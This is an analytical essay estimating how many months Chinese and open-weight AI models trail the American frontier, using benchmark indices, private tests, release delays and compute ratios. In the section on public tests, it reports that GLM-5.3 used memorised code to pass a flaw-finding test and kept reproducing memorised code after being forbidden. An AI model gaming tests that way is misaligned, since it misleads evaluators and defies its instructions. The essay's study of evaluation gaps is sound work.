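Chinese laboratories and developers of open-weight models usually take longer to match a frontier model than the leading American laboratories take to match each other. Estimates of how much longer vary widely. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June, Stanford's AI Index Report suggested Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage, while David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months.

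Several organisations have tried to measure the gap. Epoch AI averaged the gap between closed and open-weight models on its capabilities index (ECI) up to October 2025, and later did the same for January to May 2026. It also has a separate series comparing the best Chinese and American models. CAISI, the American government's AI evaluator, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. (Z.ai is another name for Zhipu AI.) *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long open-weight models took to match particular closed ones. Bloomberg Intelligence tracks scores on the public leaderboard LiveBench, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives Bloomberg's October result. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published an estimate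 in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Source | Follower | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average, 7 ECI points |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 8 ECI points |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
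| Cloutier and colleagues | Open-weight match for o1 | September 2024 to May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open-weight match for Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 to April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open-weight match for GPT-5.2 | December 2025 to June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
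| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's estimate | Open-weight models | September 2026 | 4 months |
| The Business Times, on Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 3% lower score on LiveBench |

### Why Epoch's averages differ

Epoch AI's first estimate of the average open-weight gap, which its headline rounds down to three months, has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its estimate for early 2026 is four months, well inside that interval. Epoch AI calls the newer gap slightly larger, but the difference is too small to show that open-weight models were falling further behind.

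Epoch also calculated the two averages differently. For the first, it measured how long after closed models open-weight models reached each score level, then averaged over the levels. For 2026, it averaged over the days in the period, which gives long lags more weight because a long lag spans many days even if it covers only a few points of score.

The seven-month average lag for Chinese models is also taken over days, and it includes the longest lag recorded. No Chinese model matched GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released it, so that lag accounts for most of the first year of the series.

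Epoch's rule for catching up was also stricter for Chinese models. A Chinese model had to come within one point of an American one, whereas an open-weight model counted as having caught up once the difference was no longer statistically significant. Under the looser rule, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 128 points, was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 130, so the open-weight gap was zero from July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. A one-point rule would have left that gap open. Llama is American, so it could not have closed the Chinese gap under either rule. Without the allowance for uncertainty, Epoch gets an open-weight gap of six months for 2026, which is close to the Chinese average.

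Revisions to the scores can also change the gap. In the scores used for the Chinese series, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, was 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3, and Epoch AI reported that no Chinese model had yet passed o3. In the scores Epoch used for its 2026 average, the same model was 0.8 points below o3, which would count as a match under the one-point rule.

### Timing the match to a single model

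Cloutier and colleagues argue that no fixed set of tests suits the whole period, because developers improve on each benchmark until it no longer distinguishes their models. They divide the period into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use four benchmarks for each. They set the best result in an era to 100, score the other models relative to it and average the four results. Then they count the months until an open-weight model matches the closed model that began the era.

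OpenAI began the reasoning era with o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later and was 12.1 points behind on this measure. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the agent era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each era.

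That conclusion depends partly on which model opened the agent era. They chose Opus 4.5 because most experts date the era from it, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. An open-weight model took six months to match GPT-5.2, so measured from that model the gap shrank from 8.5 months by about 30% rather than by half. OpenAI and Anthropic also released models more often, every 51 days on average in the agent era compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. The gap therefore grew from about two releases to almost three, even though it shrank from 8.5 months to 4.8.

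The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On Epoch's index, the original R1 had already passed o1-mini in January 2025, 130 days after o1-mini came out. That is about half the 8.5 months that Cloutier and colleagues measured for the same two companies.

Still, timing single matches measures how long followers needed after a step change, while an average over every day also includes quieter periods when nobody had a new method to copy. If the first developer reaches transformative AI with a new method, the 8.5 months after o1 may be a better guide to its lead than an average of three or four months.

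### Several estimates for one model

Several groups have estimated how far behind GLM-5.2 was, which makes it easier to see where their disagreement comes from. Like Epoch, CAISI used item response theory to fit one capability score to each model's results, in this case on tests of hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues used different tests and also found a six-month gap between GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2, which passed it.

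On the Artificial Analysis index the model was only 3.4 months behind. Zhipu claimed that in coding it was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so the coding gap would be two months at most.

CAISI's software results suggest why the developer's figure is so much shorter. The gap is much wider on a test that Zhipu could not have prepared for. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real code, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

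CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier, which would put it at about the level of August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The estimate used nine benchmarks, two of which CAISI describes as held-out and uncontaminated. The fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six between April and June is weak evidence that the gap was closing, since it compares one model from DeepSeek with one from Zhipu.

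### Small gaps in score, long gaps in time

Bloomberg Intelligence's series appears to show Chinese models catching up rapidly on LiveBench. The best Chinese model was about 15% behind early in 2026 and 9% behind in May. It was 6% behind in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap was 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, which scored 81.1 compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model.

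A percentage like this does not measure time, and its size depends on the scale. In early 2026 the average ECI gap of 8 points was about 5% of the leader's score, but it corresponded to four to six months. On LiveBench, a 2.3-point gap would equal almost five months if the top score rose by half a point a month, and a little over one month if it rose by two points.

The percentage can also shrink when the follower is not catching up. For example, by the ECI formula, a leader with an ECI of 160 should score 96% on ARC-AGI, and a follower 8 points behind should score 80%. If both then gain 8 points, which takes the frontier about seven months at its recent speed, they should score 99% and 96%. The follower goes from 16% behind to 4% behind, but is still 8 ECI points behind.

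That is close to the fall that Bloomberg Intelligence reported, but this effect probably explains only part of it. LiveBench's top score is 83.4 out of 100, so the test as a whole still has room to separate models, though some of its parts may not. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include an extreme case of this. The model averaged 95.8% across three school-level mathematics contests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-5.5 averaged 97.7%. An index made of those four tests would have put GLM-5.2 about 2% behind.

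The rankings also show a wider gap than the percentage does. The Business Times reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench and that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea nevertheless described the DeepSeek model's performance as comparable to that of the leading American systems, which may be right for many buyers.

A large gap in score can also go with a fairly short gap in time. In June, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* put Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days before, about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis tests. It put GLM-5.2 only about four months behind, because a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out in February. A new American model widens the gap in score on the day it comes out, but the backward-looking gap in time is still measured from the release of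 the older model that the follower has matched.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

The Chinese and open-weight gaps are similar because mostly the same models determine both. Epoch AI points out that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while frontier American models have stayed closed. Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, for example, were among the strongest Chinese models when they came out in early 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of both.

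American open-weight models have at times shortened the open-weight gap. Llama 3.1-405B scored 128 in July 2024, compared with 125.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released a month earlier. By the following summer the order had reversed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 141 in August 2025, 5 points less than the open-weight Qwen3 model Alibaba had released 11 days before. In December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was also much further behind the frontier than Moonshot's latest model.

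Some Chinese models are closed, which can make the Chinese gap shorter than the open-weight gap. Alibaba, for instance, sells access to its Qwen Max models without publishing the weights. So far this has made little difference. In Epoch's scores from the end of 2025, the closed Qwen3-Max had 145.28 points and the open-weight Qwen3 from July had 145.26.

Delays in publishing weights are more likely to cause a lasting difference. Moonshot planned a delay of only days for Kimi K3, but Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

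### Whether the gap has narrowed

The table uses Epoch's scores to time how long Chinese models took to match five American ones. All five Chinese models are open-weight.

| American model | Release | Chinese model that matched it | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 months |
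| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 months |

Whether the gap has narrowed depends on the starting point. It has clearly narrowed since GPT-4, and since o3 it has narrowed from more than nine months to about five. But DeepSeek matched o1-mini faster than any Chinese laboratory matched the later models in the table, so since late 2024 the gap has widened and then returned to roughly where it was. DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 caught up with a frontier that had barely moved for months, or with a method that was only months old. In 2025, OpenAI and Google improved on that method several times before Chinese laboratories responded.

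Measured in points, the gap changed less, averaging 7 up to October 2025 and 8 in early 2026. Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's later scores. Dborin's average over 18 benchmarks was also almost flat. The measurements therefore support a real narrowing since 2023, no steady trend since late 2024, and a further narrowing between January and September 2026 that could be temporary. Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, although commentators have described China as "catching up" throughout.

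Most estimates of the gap for 2026 from the general indices are between four and eight months. Shorter estimates mostly come from measuring on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, or from indices dominated by coding and office tasks.

### The releases of late 2026

Chinese models looked closest to the frontier between July and early October. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5 and 1 behind GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 had gained 7 points on GLM-5.2 and cost $0.68 per task, against $2.34 for Opus 5. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect measure of real work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* similarly argues that the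 Zhipu model's benchmark scores are genuine but that it is probably narrower than Claude Fable or GPT Sol.

By late November the gap looked much larger. Tom's Hardware gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47, which is 72% of the leader's score. In August the best Chinese model had 95%. The August and November scores are not on the same scale, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between. Moonshot is very unlikely to have released a successor 13 points worse than Kimi K3, so most of that drop must come from the new method. Some of the wider gap is probably real, since Fable 5.2 is newer than Opus 5, and some comes from the new method spreading the models further apart. Separating the two would require scores for all four models on one scale.

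Measured in time, Kimi K3.1 Pro was much closer. Raschka put the gap at 64 days on 4 November, which implies that a closed model first reached Kimi's score on 1 September. By 3 December his figure was 93 days. It had grown by exactly the 29 days that had passed, as would happen if nobody had published a better open-weight model. Both figures measure the time since a closed model first reached Kimi's score, so neither includes how far Fable 5.2 has moved ahead. A Chinese model could take considerably longer to match Fable 5.2.

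Tom's Hardware projects a gap of up to nine months because it expects export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation to slow Chinese laboratories down. The article also cites an Epoch figure of six to seven months, but that figure, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only GLM-5.3's hacking ability, not general capability.

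## Correcting benchmark gaps for bias and unreleased models

Most raw estimates for 2026, based on test scores and release dates, put Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind the frontier. thezvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* makes a case that one model is four to seven months behind, but only by setting aside the model's missing features, its weaker ability to generalise, its distillation from Claude, and the whole class of models like Claude Mythos Preview. Most such omissions make the measured gap too short, but some make it too long, and a few are large enough to change an estimate by months.

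### Public tests flatter followers

Anyone can download a public benchmark, so its questions can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also keep adjusting a model's training until its score goes up. If followers do more of this than leaders, public benchmarks will make the gap look smaller than it is. One way to check is to measure the gap on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see.

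The researchers who run WeirdML, one of the benchmarks in Epoch's index, made this comparison in spring 2026. They chose 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, and took most of the scores from Epoch's database. For each benchmark they set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months from the first closed model to cross a threshold to the first open-weight model to cross it. For example, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and each threshold counted as a separate measurement. This gave them about 110 measurements.

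On the public benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind. On the private ones they were eight to ten months behind, so the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. On both sets the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, which is some reason to think the trend is real. Restricting the analysis to Chinese models made little difference from July 2024 on.

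Tuning may not explain the whole difference. The private set includes FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and METR's long tasks, while the public set includes older tests of knowledge and school mathematics. Followers might be worse at hard, unfamiliar problems. Reasoning had the largest gap of any skill group, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

CAISI's two software tests of GLM-5.2 are a slightly better comparison, and the model was again much further behind on the unpublished test. But the two tests use different tasks, so they do not settle the question either.

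The WeirdML researchers list several weaknesses in their own data, and most of them would make the private gap look too long:

- People who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions. Faults in the hosting can lower a model's score without anyone noticing.
- Some of the private tests are only partly private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and ARC-AGI questions pass through the closed companies' servers during testing. Either could have raised closed models' scores.
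- The first model past a threshold is often one that got lucky, which favours whichever side has more models in the test. That is usually the closed side.

Many of the older scores also came from developers' own reports. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 decide which measurements to accept, though they checked its decisions and overruled some, always to include more data.

The researchers also suspect that the gap in real work is longer than even the private tests suggest. All developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks use, but the big closed companies have more varied data and more business customers to learn from. They call this speculation.

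Keeping a benchmark's questions private doesn't help much if the test uses public material. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had forbidden it. But Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too. This inflates the scores of leaders and followers alike, and it shortens the measured gap only if followers gain more, which nobody has shown.

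### The gap differs by skill

An index of general capability averages over skills, and the follower may be two months behind in one skill and 10 months behind in another. Hacking is the skill with the most separate measurements.

| Source | Follower | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | Internal hacking tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
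| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network break-in | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open-source models | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's finding of 16 October 2026 comes from its cyber index. According to Epoch AI's introduction to the index, it combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw in a program. The result is not a reliable measure of the general gap, although Tom's Hardware's November article used it as one, because a model's ability to build exploits can be well ahead of or behind its other abilities. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but four months behind in hacking. Kimi K3 was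 much further behind in hacking than its general scores suggested.

AISI summarises its July results as a gap of four to seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged further on the simulated break-in, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model even at release. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall on a long attack for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

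AISI warns that these results do not support inferences about other capabilities or predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

On one benchmark, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated most of that jump about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The benchmark, ExploitBench, tests how far a model can get in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Zhipu then reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Zhipu's figure for GLM-5.2 was 3 points higher than CAISI's, so the two sets of scores are roughly comparable.

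Anthropic more or less agrees. On 29 September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in stressing the danger of Zhipu's models, but it was also admitting that its own lead had been short. Epoch's longer figure for GLM-5.3 comes from a wider set of tests that Zhipu did not choose.

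Other skills have far fewer measurements. On a test in which models answer questions about photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture, the gap was about seven months in September, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Correcting for skill can therefore widen or narrow the estimated gap. For a particular danger, a measured gap in the relevant skill is a better starting point than an adjusted general gap.

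### Models that companies keep to themselves

Release dates also leave out the time companies keep finished models to themselves, which was at least six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview. Most people still could not use the model after Anthropic announced it. The first generally available model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff first had a version of Mythos Preview.

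scaling01 points out that the version staff had in February may not be the one Anthropic announced, and that no equivalent dates exist for other models. In July, scaling01 also presumed that Claude Fable 5.1 had already finished training. It came out on 1 September, so if that guess was right, Anthropic held it for at least six weeks.

The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds a personal estimate of two months to Epoch's seven-month average gap for Chinese models. scaling01 suggests adding about one month for American laboratories' more thorough safety testing.

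The evidence for the Chinese side of this correction is weaker. Outsiders can see how long a company waits between selling access to a model and publishing the weights. Zhipu, for instance, put GLM-5.3 on sale on 14 August and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after more safety testing. But how long Zhipu had a working model before 14 August isn't public, and each week of that earlier wait would shorten the correction by a week.

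The follower's wait before releasing a model does not shorten the window for people who download models, because they get the capability on the day the weights come out, however long the Chinese laboratory has had it. The leader's whole delay therefore counts.

For a backward-looking gap, the relevant delay is the one before the release of the older model that the follower has matched. Anthropic was unusually careful with Mythos Preview because it could be used to attack other people's computers, so applying its six-week delay to an ordinary model from 2025 probably overcorrects. For a developer of transformative AI, six weeks could be too short, since the developer would have even stronger reasons for caution and might never release the system.

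### Matching a score and matching its use

A follower that reaches the leader's score has shown that it can run its model well enough to take a test, but using the model widely requires far more compute. If two countries were racing, scaling01 argues, it would matter whether one had a million of Nvidia's latest chips or only older, slower ones, because the chips determine how many copies of a model it can run and how fast.

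Hardware requirements already limit people who download models. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips, Tom's Hardware reports. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier. The lead over somebody with a gaming computer is therefore considerably longer than the lead over a company that can rent a data centre.

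Whether a compute disadvantage matters depends on what the model is used for. One copy may be enough to write an exploit, but automating AI research would take a very large number of copies working at once. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and an equally capable and efficient model could run only a sixteenth as many copies. ChinaTalk cites roughly that compute disadvantage for Chinese laboratories.

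The time needed to close such a difference follows from how fast the follower's capacity grows. If it has *k* times less capacity than the leader had on the day it matched the model, and its capacity doubles every *d* months, it needs

extra time = *d* × log₂(*k*).

With *k* = 16 and a doubling every six months (a rate chosen only for illustration), that is four doublings, or two years. The leader would also have added capacity in that time.

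The followers' real disadvantage may be smaller because some of their models are cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. If the prices reflected compute, a leader with sixteen times as many chips could run only about six and a half times as many copies. But prices also include profit, and Anthropic can probably charge more than Zhipu. Some followers' models are also large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 infers from remarks by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion.

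### Correcting a seven-month gap

Epoch's average gap for Chinese models, seven months, is a convenient starting point. The WeirdML comparison's factor of almost two applies to gaps measured only on public tests, and Epoch's index already includes private ones such as FrontierMath. Multiplying by the full factor would therefore overcorrect, giving 12 to 13 months. The WeirdML midpoints were five months on public tests and nine on private ones, and an even mixture would give seven.

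A better correction is one to three months, the difference between seven months and the private range of eight to 10. The low estimate here uses zero instead of one because most of the known weaknesses make the private gap look too long.

The low estimate of the correction for unreleased models is one month. This is scaling01's figure for safety testing, and about what is left of Anthropic's six-week wait if the Chinese laboratory waits two weeks. The middle estimate is ChinaTalk's two months. The high estimate is three and a half months, the time from when staff first used Mythos Preview to when Fable 5 went on sale, assuming the Chinese laboratory doesn't wait at all.

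| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Tests that flatter followers | +0 | +2 | +3 |
| Models held back | +1 | +2 | +3.5 |
| Corrected gap | 8 months | 11 months | 13.5 months |

The gap reaches either end of the range only if both corrections are at their extremes, so it is more likely to fall between roughly nine and 13 months than the full range suggests. But the table treats the raw figure as exact, even though Epoch's gaps for individual periods ran from four to 14 months. The table also combines an average over 2023 to 2025 with private tests from 2026.

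The additions differ for other raw gaps. A four-month gap on public coding tests should become about seven months before adding anything for unreleased models. AISI's gap of four to seven months for hacking came from its own tasks, so it mainly needs the correction for unreleased models, which brings it to five to 10.5 months.

The table does not adjust for scale, which is correct for a rival that needs one working copy. But if a rival wants to automate its research with as many copies as the leader had, 11 months is closer to a minimum, and any further delay depends on how much compute it can get.

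## The gap that compute alone would produce

Chinese laboratories have far less compute than the leading American ones, yet by most measurements they are less than a year behind. Learning from the leaders' models and methods may be part of the reason. Estimating how much it helps requires knowing how far behind a rival with less compute would be if it copied nothing.

### The formula

A model's capability depends largely on *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method gets the same result with half the compute, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

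Suppose that the leader has *R* times as much compute as the rival, that their algorithms are equally efficient, and that effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year for both. The rival has to increase its effective compute *R* times to reach the leader's present level. In *L* years it grows by a factor of *g*ᴸ, so it gets there when *g*ᴸ = *R*. Solving for *L* gives

lag in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*).

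Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing four to five times a year. If *R* is 16, compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, then *g* is 15 and the lag is 2.77 / 2.71 = 1.02 years, or about 12 months. With the same *R* and compute growth, the lag is about 21 months if algorithms do not improve (*g* = 5) and about 10 months if they become 6 times as efficient each year (*g* = 30). These lags are calculated from assumed growth rates and are not published forecasts.

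Because the formula uses the logarithm of *R*, each doubling of the leader's advantage adds the same amount of time, about three months when *g* is 15. A 32-fold advantage gives a lead of 15 months, and an eightfold advantage gives nine. ChinaTalk similarly argues that because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, American laboratories could give up a big share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect.

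### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that *R* stays constant. If the rival's compute grew only 3 times a year while the leader's grew 5 times, the rival would need 15 months instead of 12 to reach the leader's present level, and after one year the leader's advantage would be 27-fold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, offers weak support for a constant ratio. Ho guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories has not changed much, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. He thinks it could widen over the next two or three years because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips.

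The estimate also assumes that the rival is as skilled as the leader. This is generous to a rival that copies nothing, because it would have to make every improvement as early as the leader, with only a sixteenth of the compute for experiments. If the rival's algorithms improved by only a factor of 2 a year, the lag would be 14 months.

Finally, the formula treats all compute alike, although laboratories divide theirs between experiments, final training runs and serving customers. A rival could do a larger training run by running fewer experiments, but its algorithms would probably improve more slowly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) found that the two countries divide their compute among similar activities. This makes the assumption more reasonable for comparing countries, but it may still be wrong for two particular companies.

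### How large the advantage is

RAND put the American share of total compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a ratio of 9 to 1. A report on automated AI research from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives about 10 to 1. The 16-fold figure also comes from IFP. According to ChinaTalk, it compares the top American laboratories with the Chinese ones and includes the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

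| Source | Compute advantage | Lag if *g* is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | 6.4 | 8 months |
| Parrack | 9 | 10 months |
| IFP | 10 | 10 months |
| ChinaTalk, on IFP's other estimate | 16 | 12 months |

If the ratio were two and a half times as large in one source as in another, the lag would differ by only four months. The choice of rival still matters, because the ratio is usually larger for a single company than for a whole country. The national total is the right figure if a government could pool its companies' chips, which is one of the objections Parrack considers. Otherwise the rival is a single company. Ho reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. On average, each of them spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did, which the formula converts to a lag of more than 13 months, over twice the lag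 CAISI measured for Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

### The 13-month estimate

IFP estimated that a 16-fold compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk says the figure comes from how capabilities have historically scaled with compute. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, adds that IFP used ECI scores and describes the 16-fold ratio as an advantage in training compute, but this is a secondary account on a market-news site, so it is weak evidence about the method. The two descriptions are consistent, and IFP seems to have used the past relationship between compute and ECI scores to estimate how long a 16-fold difference in compute would take to make up.

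The result is close to the first worked case. A 13-month lag at *R* = 16 implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, for example 5-fold from compute and 2.6-fold from algorithms. The agreement does little to confirm either figure, because both are probably based on similar growth rates.

IFP thinks distillation cuts the lead in half, which 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares to having four times as many chips. This is another hint that IFP's estimate is logarithmic, because in the formula, four times as many chips would cut a 16-fold advantage to fourfold and halve the lag exactly.

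IFP's report on automated research says that the 10-fold advantage gives the United States a lead of about eight months, and cites an American industry estimate that stopping adversarial distillation (training on a rival's model against its terms of use) could add about seven more. A 15-month lag without distillation at *R* = 10 implies that effective compute grows only about 6-fold a year. IFP's two sets of figures therefore imply different growth rates, and the choice between them changes the lag at a 16-fold advantage from 13 months to 18.

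### How efficiency helps the follower and the leader

An increase in *g* shortens the lag, but it does not reduce the leader's advantage in effective compute. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Suppose that a capability takes 90 units of compute this year and that only the leader has that many. A year later, algorithms are three times as efficient, so a rival with 30 units can reach the same capability without buying more chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. Meanwhile, the leader's 90 units can do what 270 would have done a year earlier, so it can train a model that nobody could have trained then. They call this the performance effect.

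Both effects come from the same improvement, so a capability spreads to more actors while the largest spenders move on to the next one. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest spenders will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that governments should prepare for those capabilities to become widely available later.

Better algorithms alone can let a small actor reach a fixed level of capability. An actor that had a sixteenth of the leader's compute and never added more would reach the leader's present level in about two and a half years if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. By then the leader would be well beyond that level, unless more compute had stopped producing useful gains. For someone worried about one particular danger, such as a model that can design a weapon, the spread of that capability to smaller actors matters more than who is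 ahead.

### How fast algorithms improve

The algorithmic growth rate is the most disputed number in the calculation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so algorithmic efficiency grew almost threefold each year. Their 95% interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, or growth of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. With compute growing 5 times a year and *R* = 16, that interval gives a lag of 10 to 15 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave higher but broadly consistent estimates of the rate.

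A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated a far higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*. The post measures how fast compute requirements fall for a level of capability that some model has already reached, which is the rate the lag formula needs. It groups models by capability, and in three of the groups the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 26 per year.

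| Algorithmic gain per year | Lag at *R* = 16, with compute growing 5 times a year |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| 3 times | 12 months |
| 6 times | 10 months |
| 16 times | 8 months |
| 26 times | 7 months |
| 60 times | 6 months |

At 60 times a year, the lag from compute alone would be shorter than the average gap between Chinese and American models, so copying would not be needed to explain why the gap is so small. But the 60-fold rate probably already includes copying. A commenter on the post thought that 16 to 26 times a year was a reasonable estimate of how fast the cost of achieving benchmark scores falls, but that it overstated real catch-up progress. The commenter also thought that an analysis based only on pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) understates this progress because it leaves out distillation and later training, and that 3 times a year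 was too low.

The higher rates are therefore closer to what followers achieve in practice, using every method available to them. A baseline for a rival that copies nothing needs a lower rate. A rate of 3 to 6 times a year seems defensible, and it keeps the lag between 10 and 12 months.

### Whether scarcity makes laboratories more inventive

A rival could also trail by less than the formula predicts if it used its compute better than the leader does. Epoch AI's Anson Ho doubts that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can find new methods faster. Testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and laboratories use most of their compute for experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), also improve efficiency more in larger training runs, so laboratories with the most compute benefit most.

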